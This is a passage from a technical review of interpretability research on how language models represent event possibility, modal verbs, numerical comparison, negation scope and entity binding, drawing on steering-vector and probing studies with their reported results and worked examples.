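In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that represent event possibility in 11 models. They took their sentences from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), a study of human judgment that gives each of 70 everyday actions four endings.

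| Action | Probable | Improbable | Impossible | Inconceivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baking a cake inside | an oven | an airfryer | a freezer | a sigh |
| chilling a drink using | ice | snow | fire | yesterday |
| washing your hair with | shampoo | detergent | a rainbow | applause |

An impossible event breaks a law of nature but could happen in a story. An inconceivable one makes no sense in any world.

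Hu and colleagues asked 149 people to sort the events by category. The answers matched the intended category 96% of the time for probable events, 55% for improbable, 63% for impossible and 83% for inconceivable. Another 50 people rated how likely the events were on a slider from 0 to 100. Impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable events 4.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People therefore seem to use more than likelihood to tell these two categories apart, although the slider is too coarse to separate one in a million from one in a trillion.

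For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector from the activations at the full stop. They call these modal difference vectors. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one lay further along the vector. They then tried the vectors on three other datasets:

- One included events that are impossible for biological reasons, such as being born with two wings.
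- One used the same words in a different order, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".
- One used misleading word associations. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense made of related words, while "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" is merely unlikely.

In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors did at least as well as comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences, and sometimes much better. This held for every pair of categories in the new datasets. The vectors also beat random directions and the main directions along which ordinary text varies. They did well even on pairs like the microscope and the traveler, where sentence probability systematically failed. This is strong evidence that the vectors track more than word association or the probability of the text, two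 explanations that are hard to rule out for early truth probes.

The evidence for the vector from impossible to inconceivable is weaker, because none of the new datasets contained both categories. In the original sentences, the inconceivable endings are abstract or non-physical nouns like "a sigh", so this vector might only detect whether the last noun is concrete. Lepori and colleagues found that other sentences' positions along the vector correlated with how easy people found them to picture, and suggest that imagination helps people separate the two categories, but a direction for concrete nouns would produce much the same correlation.

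### Size, training and human judgments

The vectors did worse in models with fewer than two billion parameters, where sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events. This difference may be due as much to better training as to size, because four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and all five larger ones are much more recent.

The order in which the distinctions appear is better supported, because it was the same across model sizes, across layers and over the training of OLMo-2-7B. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest. They then distinguished probable from impossible events, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also struggle with the last distinction and tend to call improbable events impossible.

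Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to predict how people would disagree. They described each sentence by its position along three of the vectors and fitted a simple statistical model to the share of people who chose each category. The table shows some predictions, based on Gemma-2-9B, of the share of people who would call an event possible.

| Someone is about to… | People | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
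|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The comparison favors the vectors, because they give three numbers per sentence and sentence probability gives only one. But three random directions also predicted the answers less well than the vectors did.

The steering results are preliminary. Lepori and colleagues added a vector, multiplied by five, at every position while Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B completed 30 sentence openings. Without steering, Gemma continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Steering towards the impossible gave "new song" and "video game", and steering towards the inconceivable gave "smile". But Llama still completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "bat" when steered towards the inconceivable.

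They measured success by how surprising the new text was to the unsteered model. Surprise rose from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, as intended. But any vector that disrupts a model will make its output more surprising, and they compared their vectors only with no steering, not with random vectors.

### How sure a model sounds

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies how models express uncertainty when answering trivia questions. It defines an answer's verbal uncertainty as 1 minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scores higher than "Bournemouth". In practice, another language model assigned the scores.

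The researchers prompted each model to express uncertainty and selected the questions with the most and least uncertain answers. They then computed the difference-in-means vector from the least to the most uncertain group at the last token of the question. The model had not yet begun its answer, so the vector can't simply be detecting words like "maybe" in it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. Vectors from three question sets were similar in the middle and later layers, and steering worked across the sets, which is evidence against the vector merely detecting obscure questions.

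How sure a model sounds can differ from how settled its answer is. To measure the latter, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and computed

$$\text{semantic entropy}=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of group c. If every answer names Bournemouth, the entropy is 0. If half name Bournemouth and half name Reading, it is log 2, or about 0.69.

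In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on one question set, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on the third. The 0.05 exaggerates the mismatch because Llama refused 43% of the questions in that set, and a model that answers "I don't know" every time has high verbal uncertainty but zero semantic entropy. The mismatch is more worrying when a model gives a different answer each time it is asked the same question and sounds sure of all of them.

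Ji and colleagues steered the model when an answer was probably wrong according to the two measures. They set the vector's strength equal to the gap between the measures, up to a limit, so that the uncertainty the model expressed would match how unstable its answers were. The table gives averages over the three question sets. Before steering, nearly all wrong answers sounded confident.

| Model | Wrong and confident | Wrong but hedged, after steering | Refused | Correct |
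|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Confident errors fell by about 30% in relative terms, and correct answers also fell slightly. In the smaller Llama and Mistral, however, about two-thirds of the improvement came from refusing to answer rather than hedging.

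Random vectors also helped. On one question set, they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, close to the real vector's 19.0%. The real vector was clearly better on the other two sets. On one of them, the rate was 26.2% with the real vector and 35.2% with random vectors.

A single score for uncertainty also simplifies how people understand hedges. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages what range of confidence an answer conveyed. The ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Japanese speakers attributed less confidence to strongly worded answers than the other speakers did, so a vector calibrated on English might make a model sound too sure or too hesitant in another language.

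### Why neither result gives a direction for "might"

The vectors for event possibility carry information about the content to which an operator could apply, as base truth does in the work on negation and plausibility does in the work on syllogisms. Lepori and colleagues compared sentences that differed in words such as "oven" and "freezer", but never compared "is" with "might be". One could check this interpretation with "Nobody can chill a drink using fire", a true and ordinary remark about an impossible event. A vector that tracks the event should place this sentence near "Someone chilled a drink using fire", and one that tracks the whole claim should not.

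Steering verbal uncertainty comes closer, since it can turn "Bournemouth" into "maybe Bournemouth". But the same vector can produce "I don't know", which doesn't present Bournemouth as a possibility. Speakers can also be certain that something is merely possible, as in "It could definitely rain". Making that speaker less certain should weaken "definitely" and leave "could" unchanged. As with the negation vector in translation, the output can contain the right word even if the model hasn't computed what that word implies.

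### What "might" and "must" require

Logicians usually explain modal words with possible worlds, or ways things could be. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) describe the standard account in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, on which "It must be raining" is true if it is raining in every world that the evidence leaves open, and "It might be raining" is true if it is raining in at least one. "Possibly p" is therefore equivalent to "not necessarily not p". *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) likewise notes that one can derive possibility from necessity.

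"Must" therefore works like "and" across worlds, and "might" works like "or", so the earlier scoring scheme for "and" and "or" applies here. Suppose there are two open worlds, and p scores +1 in each world where it is true and −1 in each where it is false. "Must p" scores the sum of these two values minus 1, and "might p" scores the sum plus 1. For "not must not p", the inner "not" flips the sign of the sum, "must" subtracts 1 and the outer "not" flips the sign of the result, which gives the sum plus 1, the same score as "might p".

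| World 1 | World 2 | "Must p" | "Might p" | "Not must not p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | −(−2 − 1) = +3 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −(0 − 1) = +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −(2 − 1) = −1 |

The last two columns agree, as the equivalence requires. Replacing "must" with "might" always adds 2, so a model could represent the change as a shift. Both uses of "not" reverse a sign, which a shift can't do. A model could therefore have a real must-to-might direction, but it would satisfy the equivalence only if it also handled negation correctly on both sides of the modal word.

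The scheme also needs information about several worlds, not just whether p is true in the actual one. If a coin landed tails, "It landed heads" is false, but whether it might have landed heads depends on whether the coin had a heads side. So no vector can turn a representation that encodes only whether p is true into one that encodes whether p is possible.

Storing how likely p is would be better, but still not enough. Suppose the keys are equally likely to be upstairs or downstairs, and there is an even chance of rain. The keys might be upstairs while it rains, but they can't be both upstairs and downstairs. All the individual likelihoods are 50%, so they can't explain the difference.

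### Whether models respect the equivalence

Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models from 2024 or earlier on inferences like these. Almost all accepted the step from "might be upstairs and might be downstairs" to "might be both upstairs and downstairs". One would expect this mistake from a model that tracks only how likely each claim is, though the test can't show that this was the cause.

Most models accepted that "Mary might not have been at the wedding" is equivalent to "It's not the case that Mary must have been at the wedding", but they didn't apply the equivalence consistently. Many accepted arguments like "If Mary went, Sue must have gone too; it's not the case that Sue must have gone; so Mary didn't go". Some of the same models rejected such arguments when the second premise was like "Sue might not have gone". If the two phrases led to the same internal representation, swapping them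 could not change the answer. More likely, the models recognised a familiar form of argument in the first version, as Holliday and colleagues suggest.

"Probably" falls halfway between "must" and "might" on the scale in the table, so its score is just the sum. Reversing the sum twice changes nothing, so "probably p" implies "not probably not p". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found that 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, were right about this inference only 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all the inferences tested, only nine models did better than guessing both when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no".

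Many of the models preferred one answer. Some of the questions were also confusing, such as those beginning "Does it not follow that", which people often use to invite agreement. But only ten models passed when Hasan and colleagues counted just the questions without negation, so the wording doesn't fully explain the failures.

These models had to answer with little or no intermediate reasoning, which can greatly affect accuracy. In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) gave models modal problems along with the rules for interpreting them. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4% when it answered directly and 88.1% in reasoning mode. A model that needs to write out its reasoning may never represent the result of a modal operator in a single activation, in which case there would be no direction to find there.

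### Rules and guesses

"Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex is required to be there or that the speaker infers it, for example from Alex's empty bedroom. "May" is similarly ambiguous between permission and possibility. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested whether models separate these senses. They averaged the activations at the modal word for each sense, then assigned each new example to the sense whose average was closer in direction.

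The table gives the accuracy for "must" in three models, first for isolated sentences and then for sentences with a context chosen to make the sense clear.

| Model | Isolated: rule | Isolated: conclusion | With context: rule | With context: conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 95% | 87% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 99% | 8% | 97% | 97% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98% | 19% | 93% | 93% |

Başar and colleagues attribute the low scores to frequency, because "must" usually states a rule in written English. But in GPT-2 and Pythia, the activation at "must" also depends only on that word and the ones before it, whereas RoBERTa processes text in both directions and can use clues like "must be" and "must have". Taking the activation at a later word would make the comparison fairer.

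The high scores with context are hard to interpret because the averages could reflect a difference in subject, such as school rules versus an empty bedroom, rather than two senses of "must". Repeating the test at the word just before "must" would help, since equally high scores there would mean that they came from the context. Başar and colleagues mention an earlier study by Wagner and Zarrieß (2023), which trained classifiers on BERT's activations for modal words. None of this work tested the effect of adding a vector for "might" or "must".

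Work on obligation has mostly measured what models output. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that most models classified fewer than 20% of commonplace sentences as expressing an obligation, and that adding words of obligation raised the share for most models. Negated versions of these words had a similar effect. This suggests that the models respond strongly to the words themselves, although classifying a negated sentence as an obligation isn't always a mistake, since "You must not leave" expresses one. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, 2026) reports that AI-generated text contains fewer instances of "must", "should" and "have to" than contemporary human writing.

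Permission and obligation obey the same equivalence as possibility and necessity. For example, you may leave if you are not required to stay. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) provides matching inferences about norms and about knowledge, including the inference from "not certain" to "might not". One could build a must-to-may vector from sentences about rules and add it to sentences about evidence. If the model then inferred from "The keys must be upstairs" that they might be somewhere else, the vector would represent something shared by the rule and evidence senses of "must" and "may".

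## Comparison

Researchers understand comparison much better than "might" and "must", at least for numbers. One reason is that comparison requires simpler algebra.

### A subtraction and a threshold

Suppose a model stores size along a direction w, so that w·a is the size of the thing with activation a. Then a is larger than b exactly when

$$w\cdot(a-b)>0$$

The score is 60 − 10 = 50 for 60 and 10, and −50 for 10 and 60. One subtraction and a threshold at zero give the right answer for every pair.

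To compare 60 and 10, the model has to keep track of which number came first. If it added both numbers along the same direction, it would get 70 in either order. It can instead store the first number along a direction v₁ and the second along a perpendicular direction v₂, both of length one. The activation is then 60v₁ + 10v₂, and its dot product with v₁ − v₂ is 60 − 10 = 50. A linear readout can therefore compare two numbers when the model has only added their vectors, but no linear readout could get the truth of a sentence from b and q.

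Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, proved that training favours storing items along a line if the model compares them with a fixed linear readout and a penalty keeps their vectors short. Only the part of a vector along the readout's direction affects the comparison, so any other part adds length for no benefit. The solution with the shortest vectors is a row of evenly spaced points. A tiny transformer trained only on neighbouring pairs from a list of 15 items learned roughly this arrangement and could then compare items further apart, though both the line and the accuracy deteriorated with more training. The items at the two ends were also more widely spaced than the rest. Singh attributes this to end items having only one neighbour, but that is also true in the proof, which gives even spacing.

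### From "larger" to "smaller"

Asking for the smaller number instead of the larger one reverses every answer. If c is +1 when the question asks for the larger number and −1 when it asks for the smaller, the first number is the right answer when c × w·(a − b) is positive.

| Numbers | Question | w·(a − b) | c | Product | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 10 | larger | +50 | +1 | +50 | first |
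| 10 and 60 | larger | −50 | +1 | −50 | second |
| 60 and 10 | smaller | +50 | −1 | −50 | second |
| 10 and 60 | smaller | −50 | −1 | +50 | first |

Changing the question lowers the score by 100 for one pair and raises it by 100 for the other, so adding the same vector to both cannot produce both changes. This is the same exclusive-or pattern as b × q. A direction for "smaller" could still work as a flag that makes later layers choose the other number.

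### Inside a model that finds the maximum

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers across its 28 layers. Each prompt gave one solved example and ended with a phrase like "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

By layer 13, the activations for different numbers lie on a curved surface. To find out whether the comparison uses the whole surface, Hindupur and colleagues searched for a single direction u that controls the answer, using a method similar to the search for the direction that links years to verb tense. In one test, they ran the model on 99 and 61, then on 12 and 61, and copied the first number's position along u from the first run into the second. The model answered "12". The copied position changed which of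 the two numbers the model chose, but the model still wrote that number as it appeared in the second prompt, 12 rather than 99.

This worked in 94% of 400 test cases. But when Hindupur and colleagues replaced the whole activation at the same place, only 7% of answers began with the right digit, although the whole activation includes the position along u. The rest of the activation must somehow counteract the change. So u can control the comparison, but it may not be exactly what the model normally uses. They acknowledge that such searches can find shortcuts, though a second search gave almost the same direction.

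The evidence for the next step is stronger. An attention head in layer 14 attends from the second number to the first and adds information about the first number's size along a direction v₁. The second number's size lies along another direction, v₂. The cosine between them is −0.08, so they are almost perpendicular, as in the worked example. The table shows how often copying each part from another run, always at the position of the second number, changed the winner, judged by the first digit of the answer.

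| Copied part | Runs differ in first number | Runs differ in second number |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, in the copying head's output | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| v₂ | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| v₁ and v₂ separately | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| The plane containing v₁ and v₂ | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| The whole activation at layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| One direction at layer 15 | 100.0% | 65.5% |

The plane has only two of the activation's 3,584 dimensions but works nearly as well as the whole activation. Copying the position along v₁ succeeded 46% of the time in the head's output and 71% of the time in the residual stream, so other heads probably also carry some information about the first number.

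The model compares the numbers in parts, although a linear readout from this plane could determine which is larger. Some MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers only within a limited range, and others detect which range the numbers are in. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results into a comparison that works for all two-digit numbers. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 important neurons across the two layers. Holding these neurons at their original values made copying the plane much less effective.

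The result appears along one direction at layer 15, with roughly one value when the first number is larger and another when the second is. In the last row of the table, this direction worked perfectly for the kind of change used to find it and less well for the other kind, so it probably doesn't capture the whole result. In this model, u, v₁ and v₂ represent the sizes of the numbers and the MLP neurons compare them, so none of the three is a direction for "larger than".

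With three numbers, the model marks whether each new number is the largest so far, and an attention head in layer 20 then attends to the largest. The evidence here is weaker, because the interventions moved the logits but rarely changed the answer. All the intervention tests used numbers at least 10 apart with different first digits, so they left out the hardest comparisons.

### Why the numbers lie on a curve

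If comparison needs only a line, the curve may serve another purpose. A model that finds the larger number must also identify that number. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) studies these two tasks in a very small attention model that outputs the largest number seen so far in a sequence.

The shortest representation that supports comparison puts number i at aᵢp, where p is a fixed direction and aᵢ grows with the number. But if each possible answer j has an output vector Uⱼ, its score is

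$$a_i\,(p\cdot U_j)$$

The positive factor aᵢ scales the scores without changing their order, so the model would give the same answer for every number. Adding a constant to each answer's score would avoid this, but the model had no such constants, so it needs other dimensions to tell numbers apart.

The trained model used the order direction to compare numbers and the rest of the representation to name them. When Hindupur, Fel and Ba copied a number's coordinate along the order direction from another run, the comparison changed as intended at 40% of positions, and the number named changed at under 1%. Copying everything except that coordinate changed the number named at 92% of positions and the comparison at under 3%.

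A linear probe predicted a number's value almost perfectly (R² = 0.981), but the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the order direction. A very accurate probe for size can therefore point in a different direction from the one the model uses to compare sizes.

### Which comparison the prompt asks for

The Qwen study used only questions about the maximum, so it doesn't show how the model handles "larger" and "smaller". The model might compare the numbers in the same way for both questions and then choose the larger or smaller one, or the question might affect the comparison itself. Asking for the minimum and checking the direction at layer 15 would help distinguish these possibilities. The direction's value should stay the same if it represents which number is larger, and reverse if it represents which number is the answer.

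GPT-2, an older model, often failed to make this switch. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied prompts that give the year an event started and ask for the year it ended. Attention heads carry the starting year to the end of the prompt, and MLP blocks 8 to 11 make later years more likely. The activations were neatly ordered by year, but removing the linearly readable year information from the heads' output lowered the model's score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The researchers couldn't show that the model used this order to compare years, a gap the Qwen study tried to fill.

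When the prompt gave the ending year and asked for the starting year, GPT-2 used the same components, which still computed "greater than", so it wrongly predicted a later year. For prompts like "1741 is smaller than 17", it used other components and repeated the "41".

Larger models can do better. Marks and Tegmark found a common truth direction for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in LLaMA-2-70B, which suggests that this model had combined the comparison of the two numbers with the word "larger" or "smaller".

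The extra step may also affect accuracy. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two buildings is taller, or which is shorter. Accuracy tended to be lower when the question asked for the smaller thing, but the gap shrank in larger models and was negligible in Qwen3-32B. The gap could arise because reversing the comparison is difficult, or because more texts are about tall buildings and long rivers than short ones.

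### When the numbers are close

A linear representation of size can still be too imprecise to separate similar numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested this in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used questions that mix two notations, such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580.

They trained probes to predict the logarithm of each number. In Mistral-7B, the typical error was 2.3% on artificial questions and 19.06% on numbers in scientific papers. The position along u in Qwen also rises roughly with the logarithm. On such a scale, subtraction gives the logarithm of a ratio:

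$$\log_2 a-\log_2 b=\log_2\frac{a}{b}$$

The base-2 logarithms of 60 and 10 differ by about 2.6, but those of 580 and 570 differ by only 0.025. Because 580 and 570 are less than 2% apart, an error of only 2.3% can reverse their order.

Comparing the two predicted sizes was less accurate when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two. When they differed by less than about 15% (a log-ratio of 0.2), it was no better than guessing, which is worse than expected from an error of 2.3%.

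Yuchi and colleagues then trained probes at the end of the question to predict the log-ratio directly. These probes also became less accurate as the numbers got closer, but their accuracy fell more slowly. In four of the seven models, a probe trained only to predict which number was larger did much better than comparing predicted sizes. Those four models had probably already compared the numbers, rather than just storing two sizes that a probe could subtract.

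This last type of probe was right in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases, depending on the model, but the models' own answers were right in only 50% to 70%. The models may compute the information too late to use it, since the probes worked best in later layers. After further training that rewarded the models for a readable comparison, their average accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 91.6% after the same training without that reward. The probing experiments didn't change activations while the models ran, so they don't show how the models use this information.

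### Taller buildings and less expensive flats

Comparative adjectives relate two things, unlike a vector from "big" to "bigger", which relates two words. To judge whether one building is taller than another, a model has to find their heights, compare them and account for whether the word is "taller" or "shorter". The research on numbers mostly covers the second step.

Adjectives themselves seem to have some linear order by intensity. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, successfully ranked words like "pretty", "beautiful" and "gorgeous" using vectors from BERT. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) uses their best method, which builds one intensity vector from the differences between mild and extreme adjectives and applies it to other scales.

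Singh, by contrast, found almost perpendicular directions for digits, months and size adjectives in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But with only ten digits and twelve months, many different directions would put the items in order, so these results don't rule out a shared direction.

The best evidence that the results extend to sentences comes from questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) builds on *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) and looks for birth years, death years and latitudes in the activations at names. In Llama 3 8B, five directions were enough to predict each property with an R² above 0.8.

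They then added the main direction at the second name. This changed more answers about births and deaths than adding random vectors did, but it had little advantage for latitude, where the model had done barely better than guessing. However, they counted any change of answer. Making Messi's birth year later should change "no" to "yes" but never the reverse, so counting the two kinds of change separately would better test whether the vector represents time of birth.

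Models don't always use the sizes they can recall. Lehmann and colleagues found that models' answers often contradicted the numbers the models gave when asked directly. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger thing was in the position the model preferred in the question. Models also favored popular things. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step relied more on their own numbers.

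The comparative word can also bias the answer. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) gave six models 300 problems in which the correct answer was "more", "less" or "equal". Including one of these words in the prompt made models more likely to choose it, even when it was wrong. A word that added a fixed amount to the matching answer's score, regardless of the quantities, would have this effect. The larger models were generally less susceptible.

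"Less" adds another complication because its effect depends on the adjective. "Less expensive" and "cheaper" both indicate the lower price, but "less cheap" indicates the higher one. If "less" and "cheap" each count as −1, and "more" and "expensive" as +1, their product gives the direction of the comparison. A fixed vector for "less" therefore can't simply point toward the lower price.

A number line also explains only comparisons between sizes the model has already learned. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared familiar facts, such as the populations of countries, with new ones, such as "Leo is taller than Max". Things further apart on a line should be easier to compare, and the language models were more accurate for familiar things that were further apart. For new facts, 15 of the 18 models became less accurate as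 the number of steps between the two people grew. They seem to work through the facts one by one instead of placing Leo and Max along a direction for height.

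## Scope, stacked operators and the reliability of a single vector

To interpret a negation, a model has to keep track of what it applies to. "She did not say he left" and "She said he did not leave" each contain one "not", but the first leaves open whether he left, while in the second she says he stayed. A vector that represents only the presence of a negation is the same for both sentences.

### Position and scope

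A model could record scope by where it puts the vector. If "not" adds the vector to the activation at "say" in the first sentence and at "leave" in the second, the vector's position shows which verb the negation applies to. In the prompts that Zhou and colleagues studied, "Y" and "not Y" were distinguishable at the last token of the phrase, and attention in the middle layers then carried a representation of "not Y" to the end of the prompt. However, at the final full stop of the two sentences about saying and leaving, a single coordinate for "there is a negation" would have the same value in both.

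The translation experiments don't test scope, because Nguyen and colleagues chose where to add the vector. Their short sentences have only one clause, and in the longer ones they added the vector only to the main clause. A direct test would use "She said he left" and add the vector at "said" in one run and at "left" in another. The French translation should negate the saying in the first run and the leaving in the second. The first result is harder to get, since attention can carry what was added at "said" forward to "left".

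A search found no recent tests of scope inside language models. The closest evidence concerns the older models BERT and RoBERTa. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) trained classifiers to tell from the activation at a random word whether "not" occurred elsewhere in the sentence. Accuracy was between 72% and 77%. At the same distance from "not", accuracy was 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points higher for words inside its scope than for words outside it.

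That result may reflect clause boundaries rather than scope. As a control, Kletz and colleagues repeated the experiment in RoBERTa-large with ordinary words, comparing positions in the same clause with positions outside it. The gap was 5.5 points for "often", 4.7 for "house", 3.3 for "wrote" and 1.1 for "big", against 2.6 for "not". The classifiers also had two hidden layers, so even a large gap wouldn't have been evidence for a linear direction.

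In a related experiment, Kletz and colleagues hid a word such as "any" or "some" and tested whether its type could be predicted. "Any" usually needs a negation, as in "Sam didn't find any books". The advantage of words inside the scope over words outside it reached 8.7 points in RoBERTa-large, but the researchers didn't repeat the clause control for this task.

Position can't always determine an operator's scope. "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there" can mean that Bob's presence kept Kim away, or that Kim went for some other reason. In a model that reads from left to right, the activations at "not" and "go" are identical for both readings, because everything that could distinguish the readings comes later.

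### Tags for what belongs together

Another possibility is that the model tags an operator and its target as a pair. It does something like this for people and places. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where each of them lives. They proposed that the activation at a country is a sum,

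$$h(\text{country}, k) = f(\text{country}) + b(k)$$

where b(k) is a tag for the k-th pair. Names carry matching tags of their own. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the country whose tag matches.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two tags by averaging over many texts. They then added this difference to the first country's representation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap their tags. They did the same for the names.

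| Accuracy on the original pairs | No change | Countries' tags exchanged | Names' tags exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the first person | 99% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Question about the second person | 100% | 3% | 1% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model pair Alice with Thailand, and swapping both restored the original pairs. Random vectors had almost no effect. Moving the names or the countries past each other in the model's position encoding also had little effect, so the tags encode more than a word's position.

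An added vector can therefore carry information about structure. "Not" and "leave" might share a tag in the same way, although these experiments didn't involve operators. But a tag is another kind of flag, because it has no effect until a later layer uses it to match the two words.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traces binding to a subspace that records the order in which names and attributes appear. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two further mechanisms, one that finds the answer through the word in the question and one that points directly to the answer. If models need several mechanisms to bind simple pairs, they probably need several to represent scope too.

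### "Might not" and "cannot"

Two operators in one sentence make the problem worse, because the meaning depends on which applies first. "It might not rain" means that a dry day is possible, while "It cannot rain" means that rain is impossible. Both sentences combine possibility with negation and put the modal word before "not", so word order doesn't distinguish them. The model has to have learned how each modal word interacts with negation.

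The scoring scheme for possible worlds shows that stacked operators have to be applied in the right order. If S is the sum of p's values in two open worlds, "not" reverses the sign of the score and "might" adds 1 to it. "Might not p" therefore scores −S + 1, while "cannot p" scores −(S + 1).

| World 1 | World 2 | S | "Might not p": −S + 1 | "Cannot p": −(S + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | −1 | −3 |
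| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | +3 | +1 |

The two disagree in the middle row, where rain is possible but not certain. Adding a "might" vector and a "not" vector at the same place gives the same total in either order, so it can't produce both meanings. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes more generally that when a steering method sums the vectors for several behaviours, their order makes no difference.

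Some steering methods can avoid this problem. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compares four methods of combining two trait vectors, one of which adds each vector at a different layer. With that method, order could matter, because the model processes the first vector before the second is added. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) replaces vectors with matrices and defines AND, OR and NOT for them. But these operations combine targets for steering, such as a positive tone without a political slant, so they don't show how a model represents the words "and", "or" and "not".

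Searches found no experiments that stack operator directions to see whether they add, cancel or depend on order. Researchers would first need a vector for "might" to test combinations such as "might not" and "cannot", and the work on modality hasn't provided one.

### What two negations should do

Double negation cancels in logic, but often doesn't in ordinary language. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) cites litotes, in which a speaker uses a negated negative as an understatement. Someone who calls a plan "not impossible" is usually less hopeful than someone who calls it possible. In other constructions, the second negative strengthens the first. *From No to Know* (2025) gives the example "I ain't got no money" from African American Vernacular English.

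Standard French marks a single negation with two words, "ne" (or "n'") and "pas", and the negation feature that Nguyen and colleagues studied in Gemma-3-4B responded to both equally often. If later layers cancelled one signal with the other, the model would treat ordinary negated French sentences as affirmative. So if adding the English negation vector twice leaves the output negative, that wouldn't prove that the model mishandles double negation. The test needs a sentence whose only sensible reading is that the negations cancel, such as "It is not true that the door isn't open".

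Some models handle such sentences poorly even without steering. "It's upstairs" makes sense after "It's not true that there isn't a bathroom" but not after "There isn't a bathroom". *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) tests whether models assign such continuations a higher probability after a double negation than after a single one. Three models did poorly, and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B assigned a higher probability after the single negation. Adding "in fact" improved most models' results, but it also made all of them rate the continuation as more likely after a negated context than after a plain affirmative one. They may have relied on an association between the phrase and negation rather than on what the sentence implied.

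### Why steering fails on some inputs

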